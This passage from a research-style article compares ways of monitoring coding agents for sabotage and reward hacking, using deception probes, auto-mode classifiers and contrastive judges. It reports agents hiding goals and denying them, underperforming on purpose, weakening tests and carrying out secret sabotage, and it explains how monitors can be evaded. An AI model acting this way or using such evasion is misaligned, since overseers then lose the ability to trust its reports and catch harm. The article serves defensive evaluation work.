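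The 0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each winning probe after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will do well partly by luck. In their experiments on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the standard one when the type of deception was known in advance. AUC doesn't measure how many honest test suites any of these probes would flag.

For the shop, a developer could write a pair of instructions that targets the deception itself. The honest instruction would be to tell users whenever a component is only a stand-in, and the deceptive one would be to pass stand-ins off as real. Both would precede the same sentence about `FakePaymentGateway`. Because the word "fake" would appear in both halves, it couldn't help the probe tell them apart, so training on the pair should reduce the probe's reliance on it. This pair is only a suggestion, and what the probe learns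 from it might not transfer to real code.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose probes to match the threats they care about. However, running several probes at once raises the total false alarm rate. If five probes made independent errors, each could flag no more than about 0.2% of honest sessions to keep the total at 1%. Each could flag more if several probes flagged the same honest sessions, which would tend to happen if they all reacted to the word "fake".

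### Training on statements whose truth depends on context

Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the training data more thoroughly. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier. They made about three-quarters of these by adding a follow-up question and a short answer to an existing conversation.

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
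|---|---|---|
| honest | Yes | honest |
| honest | No | falsehood |
| deceptive | Yes | falsehood |
| deceptive | No | honest |

"Yes" and "No" can each be a lie in one row and the truth in another. The subject of the conversation doesn't help, because the same conversation can appear under both labels. A classifier that only adds up weights for words can't tell the lies from the truthful replies, since whether "Yes" is a lie depends on what came before. A linear probe can, if the model's activations represent whether the reply is false.

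The researchers use a similar trick when they apply the probe to an agent. After each step, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and score the activations twice, once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes". The suspicion score is the difference. Let $v(x)$ be the part of the probe's score that comes from the transcript *x* whichever answer follows, and $d$ the part that depends on the transcript and answer together. Then

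$$\big[v(x)+d(x,\text{No})\big]-\big[v(x)+d(x,\text{Yes})\big]=d(x,\text{No})-d(x,\text{Yes})$$

When a file is full of words like "fake" and "stub", their effect cancels out if they raise both scores equally, but not if they make "No" in particular look more like a lie.

One experiment tested whether a probe would score the same denial differently depending on whether it was true. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having that goal. With customers on the free plan, the model behaved normally, so the same denial was true. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged no more than 2% of honest denials to enterprise customers. At that threshold, it flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the equivalent true denials to free customers.

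Results were weaker on most of the other models with hidden goals. Median recall across all eight was 40% at the same false positive rate, and recall was only 5% for a model that secretly underperformed at maths. The researchers present evidence that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal in the conversations they tested.

The sabotage tests used BashArena, a set of system administration and programming tasks. Some agents had secret instructions to do one of four things: give an account full administrator rights without a password, disable a firewall, download malware or leak passwords. The table compares the share of bad steps each monitor caught at a 1% false positive rate. The probe in the last column combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

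| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the transcript | Agent's model reading the transcript | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | none | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

As in the 14 scenarios described earlier, the AUCs were much closer, at 0.967 to 0.976 for Haiku and 0.972 to 0.991 for the probe.

The secret instructions described the sabotage, so a probe might have reacted to them instead of the agent's actions. The test partly rules this out, because the harmless steps include the steps that agents with these instructions took before they began the sabotage. A probe that reacted only to the instructions would have flagged those steps too.

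More training data helped on another sabotage benchmark, where AUC was still rising when the researchers used all of their roughly 153,000 training rows. With 15,000 rows or more, drawing the same number from more kinds of source made little difference. These results don't contradict Shire and Kim, who measured false alarms on deliberately difficult harmless prompts, whereas this test measured how well the probe ranked steps overall.

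The researchers chose the 1% false-alarm rate in these results and set each threshold to meet it on the same harmless steps they used to report it, so new traffic could produce more false alarms. The rate is also per step, and honest runs by the Qwen agent averaged about 78 steps, so the rate per run would be much higher. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because broader questions caused false alarms in long runs.

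BashArena contains honest work that looks like sabotage. In 610 of its 628 tasks, the agent can reach a database server only after adding it to the firewall's list of allowed addresses. Depending on the agent, between 7 and 27 of roughly 627 honest runs included a command that removed firewall rules or made the firewall accept traffic by default. Between 17 and 29 contained the setting that grants unlimited administrator rights without a password. Such commands and settings are the system administrator's equivalent of `bypass_auth=True`, but the results don't include a separate false positive rate for them.

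## Can a monitor use context without giving sabotage a place to hide?

The name `FakePaymentGateway` can't show whether an agent's work is honest, so a monitor needs context. Context-conditioning makes the verdict depend on the task, the user's permission, the file's role and the effect of the code. In some tests it has removed more than nine in ten false alarms. But a fact that clears honest work will also clear any sabotage that shares it.

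### What each kind of context settles

| Context | What it settles in the shop | What it leaves open | Can the agent write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | whether the user wanted a test or real payments | how far a vague request extends | no |
| The file's role | whether the code is supposed to be a test | whether the live shop uses it anyway | yes, by choosing the folder and file name |
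| What the live shop can reach | whether a customer's payment could go to the fake | whether the tests still check anything | only by changing the code |
| What the agent told the user | whether the user has been misled about payments | why the agent said it | yes |
| Other runs of the same task | whether other agents needed a fake there | whether the usual approach is honest | only its own run |

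The verdict on the same code can depend on what the user asked for. If the user wanted a demonstration shop with no bank account connected, `gateway = FakePaymentGateway()` would be correct in the live shop too.

A tool can find out what the live shop can reach by starting at the file that launches the shop and following every import. If it never reaches `FakePaymentGateway`, no customer can pay into the fake. Some programs choose their components from a settings file while running, so it also helps to start the shop in a trial environment and record which gateway it creates. This evidence is better than a folder name because the agent can't connect the shop to the fake gateway without creating the connection that the tool looks for.

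But a clean result doesn't rule out sabotage of the tests themselves. Suppose the agent changes `assert receipt.total == 45` to `assert receipt.total <= 50`. The live shop doesn't run that line, but the test would now pass even with no discount. A monitor could detect this by removing the discount and checking whether the test fails.

A monitor should be more careful with the agent's own statements. If the agent says that payments work while the shop uses the fake, the statement is evidence of deception. If it says that the fake is only for tests, the monitor should check the claim against the code before lowering the score, because otherwise an agent could clear itself by writing a comment.

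### Reading the text around a suspicious word

The simplest context is the text next to the word. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this text to screen skill files, which are written instructions that developers download to teach a coding agent a task. A malicious skill file might include an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The tool assesses files rather than an agent's intent, but it has the same vocabulary problem, because legitimate documentation also mentions passwords, encoded data and risky commands.

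SkillGate works in two steps:

1. It searches the file for 530 suspicious patterns and passes any file that has none.
2. If it finds some, it gives a language model up to 20 excerpts, each with 500 characters on either side of the match, along with the file's name and path. The model decides whether the file is malicious.

The researchers tested it on 1,500 ordinary files from public repositories and 150 malicious ones written for the benchmark.

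| Method | Benign files flagged | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|
| ClawVet, an existing pattern matcher | 50.4% | 89% |
| SkillScanner, an existing scanner, without a language model | 17.4% | 47% |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 27.1% | 90% |
| SkillGate's patterns, then excerpts | 1.13% | 77% |
| The same language model reading every file in full | 1.76% | 80% |

The language model cleared 389 of the 406 benign files that the patterns had flagged. It also cleared 20 malicious files that the patterns had caught. When it read whole files instead of excerpts, it caught some of these, which suggests that the excerpts sometimes left out the incriminating part. A lower threshold would have raised recall to 82% and the false positive rate to only 1.33%, although the researchers found that threshold on the test data.

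The 1.13% is an average of three runs, which produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms. Yang and colleagues note that the provider may have updated the language model between runs.

They also assumed that attackers don't know about the tool. Whoever writes a malicious skill file also writes the 500 characters around each suspicious phrase, so an attacker who knew how the excerpts worked could reduce recall to well below 77%.

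### How much should the monitor read?

One study compared monitors that read an agent's actions, its reasoning, both, or selected excerpts. The study covered personal assistance, programming and machine learning, and some agents had a harmful side task as well as their main one.

In the excerpt design, a first model reads everything and picks out suspicious passages. A second model receives only those passages and a description of the main task, and gives the score. On the programming tasks, with a small model as the monitor and a 1% false positive rate, this design caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the next-best design.

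Some form of filtering beat reading everything in seven of the eight combinations of monitor and setting. But reading only the actions was never the best choice and was the worst in five combinations, so the agent's reasoning contained useful evidence.

The researchers read transcripts to find out why more information could make monitors less accurate. The agents often described the side task openly in their reasoning, and the monitors took this openness as a sign that the user had requested the task, even though they also had the user's actual instructions. The excerpt design has a weakness too, because the first model sometimes accepted the agent's justification and left out the worst passages.

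These results come from models released in 2025 and transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens. Filtering helped weaker monitors more, so today's models may gain less from it, though much longer transcripts could make it useful again.

### What auto mode gains from the user's words

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands, a decision the user makes in manual mode. The classifier is meant to block any action the user hasn't authorised, whatever the agent's motive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

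When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at detecting unauthorised actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So the user's request was the part of the context that prevented false alarms.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the same information again, this time with reasoning.

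| Test | Quick decision alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from employees' ordinary work blocked (10,000 cases) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. With only 52 real unauthorised actions, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

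In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An agent can't alter what the user said, but a monitor can still interpret it too broadly. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

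Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures for misses. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier with invented cases, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

The improvement came mainly from more context about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. Software can look these facts up directly, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

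The article gives no new false positive rate. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, but some of those blocks were presumably correct. A false alarm disrupts less here than with most monitors, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue.

Auto mode also exempts edits to files inside the project from its classifier, on the grounds that people can review them later through version control. The edit that puts `FakePaymentGateway` into the live shop is one of these, so the user would have to rely on somebody reading the change to catch it.

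Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test in which auto mode had an 81% miss rate across 128 system administration scenarios. Many of the risky actions got through as exempt file edits. The testers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but it shows that the exemption can matter.

### Comparing one session with others

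A reviewer who has read ten solutions to the same problem can more easily spot an odd one. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether language models also benefit from comparison. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 invented coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and 268 contain reward hacking. The models judged sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

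GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is a macro F1 rather than recall. It averages the F1 scores for finding cheating sessions and for finding honest ones. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score about 33% on the whole benchmark, so 45% is a weaker result than it sounds.

That baseline also depends on the share of honest sessions. In groups where 90% of the sessions are honest, a monitor that never raises an alarm would score about 47%, so scores from groups with different shares aren't directly comparable.

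Claude Opus 4.5's score changed the most, rising 34 points when it judged sessions in groups of ten instead of one at a time. When it judged single sessions, it never flagged an honest one but missed most of the cheating. Some false alarms remained with groups, as the three best models all flagged the same 3.5% of honest sessions, so each had a false positive rate of at least 3.5%.

Each TRACE session has its own scenario, so the models were apparently comparing different tasks. Comparing several runs of one task might work better, because they would all start from the same request. If nine agents connect the shop to a real bank and a tenth uses a fake one, the tenth run deserves a closer look.

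The comparison depends on most of the other runs being honest. Models in TRACE identified the type of cheating more accurately when the share of honest sessions was higher. In Jiang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments with no penalty for cheating, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were shortcuts, so an honest solution would look unusual among them.

Deshpande and colleagues also read some of the judges' mistakes and found that the judges often treated a user's acceptance of a bad solution as permission. The judges were more lenient when the agent was open about what it had done. Openness had a similar effect in the study of monitors' information, as did weak consent in auto mode.

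An intent monitor should still count openness in the agent's favor. If the agent tells the user, "The bank refused the connection, so the shop is using a fake for now", it hasn't deceived anyone. But the user has to receive that message before accepting the work. If the agent claims that payments work and the user then thanks it, the user hasn't consented to a fake.

### Instructions that list innocent explanations

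A developer can also tell a language-model judge what looks suspicious but is usually harmless. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *FrogNano* when they checked a small coding agent for reward hacking. They first searched the agent's commands and edits with broad rules, which flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts. The judge confirmed 31 of those, or 5.7%.

The judge's instructions warn that most flagged attempts are innocent and describe common reasons for a false alarm. Several of them apply to the shop:

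- An agent may change a test because the program's intended behaviour has changed.
- It may write throwaway test scripts that never become part of the project.
- It may read old versions of the code to find out when a bug first appeared.
- Unusual settings may have been in the project before the agent started.

Most of these explanations have a limit. For example, reading old code is fine, but finding the official fix in a later version is cheating.

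The rule for edited tests is especially useful. The judge compares the new test with a reference solution. If the reference solution would pass the test, the agent has probably just updated it. If the new test accepts behaviour that the reference solution would fail, the agent has weakened it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge some borderline cases, in which an agent sincerely tests for the wrong answer.

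Real projects don't usually have a reference solution, but the user's request can sometimes serve as one. If the shop's owner asks for a 15% discount, the agent should change the expected total from 45 to 42.50. If nobody asked for a new discount, the same edit needs an explanation.

The instructions also distinguish what an agent tried to do from what it achieved. The benchmark restores some test files before grading, so weakening one of those can't improve the agent's score. The judge still records the change as an attempt, which is right for an intent monitor.

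We can't tell from the published counts how much sabotage the exclusions miss, because the judge examined only the attempts that the rules had flagged. The judge was also told that a false alarm is worse than declining to decide. That makes sense for removing weak accusations but could be a poor choice for detecting rare sabotage.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave similar instructions to a judge of models' answers to questions. The judge was told not to count ordinary errors, transparent demonstrations, or deceptive plans that the model considered and rejected. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive answers. That score is for question answering, not coding, and it reflects the instructions as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the exclusions helped. But a test double is a kind of transparent demonstration, so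 a coding judge could use the same exclusion.

### Why not just exempt test files?

A monitor that ignored test files because they contain so much innocent vocabulary would lose important evidence of shortcuts. HackTrace reports that in the setting where agents could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts (about 2,430 of 2,478) involved changing them.

The prompts in that experiment encouraged shortcuts, so agents in ordinary use may cheat in other ways. Even so, tests are an obvious target for an agent that cheats to get a passing grade.

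Leaving test files out of the training data is a milder exemption, but it has a drawback too. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors without examples of test tampering, the detectors detected it with an AUC of only 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.99 for unfamiliar kinds of cheating in the solution itself.

Locking the tests removes one way to hide cheating, but the incentive to cheat remains. Agents that couldn't edit the tests took shortcuts in 21.6% of trajectories, compared with 16.3% for agents that could. The two settings used different prompts and problems, so locking the tests may not have caused the higher rate, but it clearly didn't stop the cheating.

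*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) takes the opposite approach to exempting tests and counts any change to the supplied test files as reward hacking, even if the agent's solution is correct. This works well in an experiment where the agent has no reason to touch those files. In the shop, the same rule would flag the agent that correctly updates the expected total for a 15% discount.

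People have hidden sabotage among tests too. In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool on many Linux systems, contained a backdoor. The attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. They hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and a script in the release package extracted it during the build. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were unusually slow.

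Test data for a compression tool often includes damaged or unreadable files, so these files didn't look out of place. A tool that followed only the imports in the source code would have missed the connection, because the build script made it. Checking what the live software can reach therefore has to include the build and install steps.

### Counting the alarms saved and the detections lost

Suppose agents make 10,000 honest changes to a company's code, including 2,000 to tests, and 100 sabotaged changes, including 40 to tests. As in the earlier example of separate thresholds, the monitor flags 12% of the honest test changes and 1% of the other honest changes. It catches 90% of the sabotage in tests and 90% elsewhere.

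In this invented example, the company could exempt the test folder, or it could clear a flagged test change only if the live shop can't reach the fake and the tests still fail when someone breaks the program on purpose. The second option's two checks clear 200 of the 240 false alarms on tests, but they also clear 6 of the 36 sabotaged test changes that the monitor had caught.

| Rule | False alarms | Sabotage caught | Sabotage caught if all of it moves into tests |
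|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 320 | 90 | 90 |
| Exempt the test folder | 80 | 54 | 0 |
| Clear test changes after checks | 120 | 84 | 75 |

The exemption removes 240 false alarms and loses 36 detections, or about 7 false alarms per lost detection. The checks remove about 33 false alarms per lost detection. The last column shows what could happen once an agent learns about the rule. A monitor with the exemption would then catch nothing, while the checks would still work as long as the agent couldn't pass them without making its sabotage harmless.

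The exchange rate also depends on how rare sabotage is. If a remedy lowers the false positive rate by $\Delta f$ and recall by $\Delta r$, and a share *p* of all changes are sabotage, then

$$\text{alarms saved per detection lost} = \frac{\Delta f\,(1-p)}{\Delta r\,p}$$

In SkillGate's benchmark, where 9.1% of the files are malicious, the language model prevented about 19 false alarms for each malicious file it wrongly cleared. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, a model with the same error rates would prevent nearly 20,000 false alarms for each malicious file it wrongly cleared.

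A bad remedy can therefore look good when sabotage is rare. If one change in 10,000 is sabotaged, even exempting the test folder would prevent about 670 false alarms for each detection lost. At five minutes per alarm, that saves 56 hours of work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the missed sabotage would do, and the damage from a backdoor in the payment system could easily outweigh the time saved.

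False alarms can also reduce detection, because reviewers stop paying attention. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more permission requests. This effect, which neither the formula nor the table includes, is an argument for accepting a small loss of recall in the monitor. The size of the benefit would depend on how carefully people read the remaining alerts.

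### When a context rule fires on honest work

Context can also create new false alarms. In August 2026, a developer of an agent monitor described a provenance rule, which flagged any step that used a file the agent had written earlier in the same session. The idea came from a real break-in in which an agent stored commands in datasets and later read them back.

The rule fired on every honest data pipeline the developer tested. A pipeline typically cleans some data, saves it, and reads it back to check the result. The shop's agent would also trigger the rule if it wrote a file of sample orders and then ran a test on them. The developer hadn't found a fix.

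Another of the developer's rules, which flagged attempts to gain administrator rights, fired on 33 harmful and 33 harmless sessions in a set of matched pairs. With rules like these, the monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of harmless ones. After the developer weakened the rules, it blocked 9.1% of harmful sessions and 4.7% of harmless ones. The false alarm rate fell almost entirely because the monitor blocked fewer sessions of both kinds.

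The developer's most relevant experiment gave the monitor a list of the tools each agent was allowed to use. False alarms fell from 41.7% to zero, but the share of harmful sessions the monitor missed rose from 25.9% to 100%. All 54 harmful sessions used only permitted tools, so a monitor that looked for unlisted tools could not detect them.

The developer sells monitoring software and built most of these tests, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the reasoning is sound. A list of permitted tools or a folder where fakes are allowed can limit the damage an agent can do, but neither can show whether the agent is using those tools or fakes honestly.

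This problem is especially difficult in security work, where an agent may have permission to attack one system but not another. The UK AI Security Institute gave a similar reason for not yet monitoring its cybersecurity evaluations in real time, noting that both expected and unauthorised behaviour can involve attacks.

### Reporting a remedy

A developer who claims to have reduced false alarms should report both the false positive rate and recall, before and after the change, for each kind of code. This table gives these figures for the checks in the constructed example, with security code now separate from the rest.

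| Kind of code | FPR before | FPR after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 12% | 2% | 90% | 75% |
| Security | 8% | 8% | 90% | 90% |
| Other | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 90% |
| All | 3.2% | 1.2% | 90% | 84% |

Recall on tests has fallen by 15 percentage points, and people who do security work still get as many false alarms as before. A buyer should know both facts, which the favorable result in the bottom row doesn't show.

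The report should also give the number of cases behind each rate. If the 75% comes from 30 of 40 sabotaged test changes, the true recall could be from about 59% to 87%. If the 90% for security code comes from 9 of 10 cases, the true recall there could be as low as 56%.

It should state which context the monitor used and which parts of that context the agent could have written. The developer should also repeat the test with sabotage placed wherever the new rule is most lenient, because recall measured on the old mix of sabotage won't show whether the rule has created a new place to hide.
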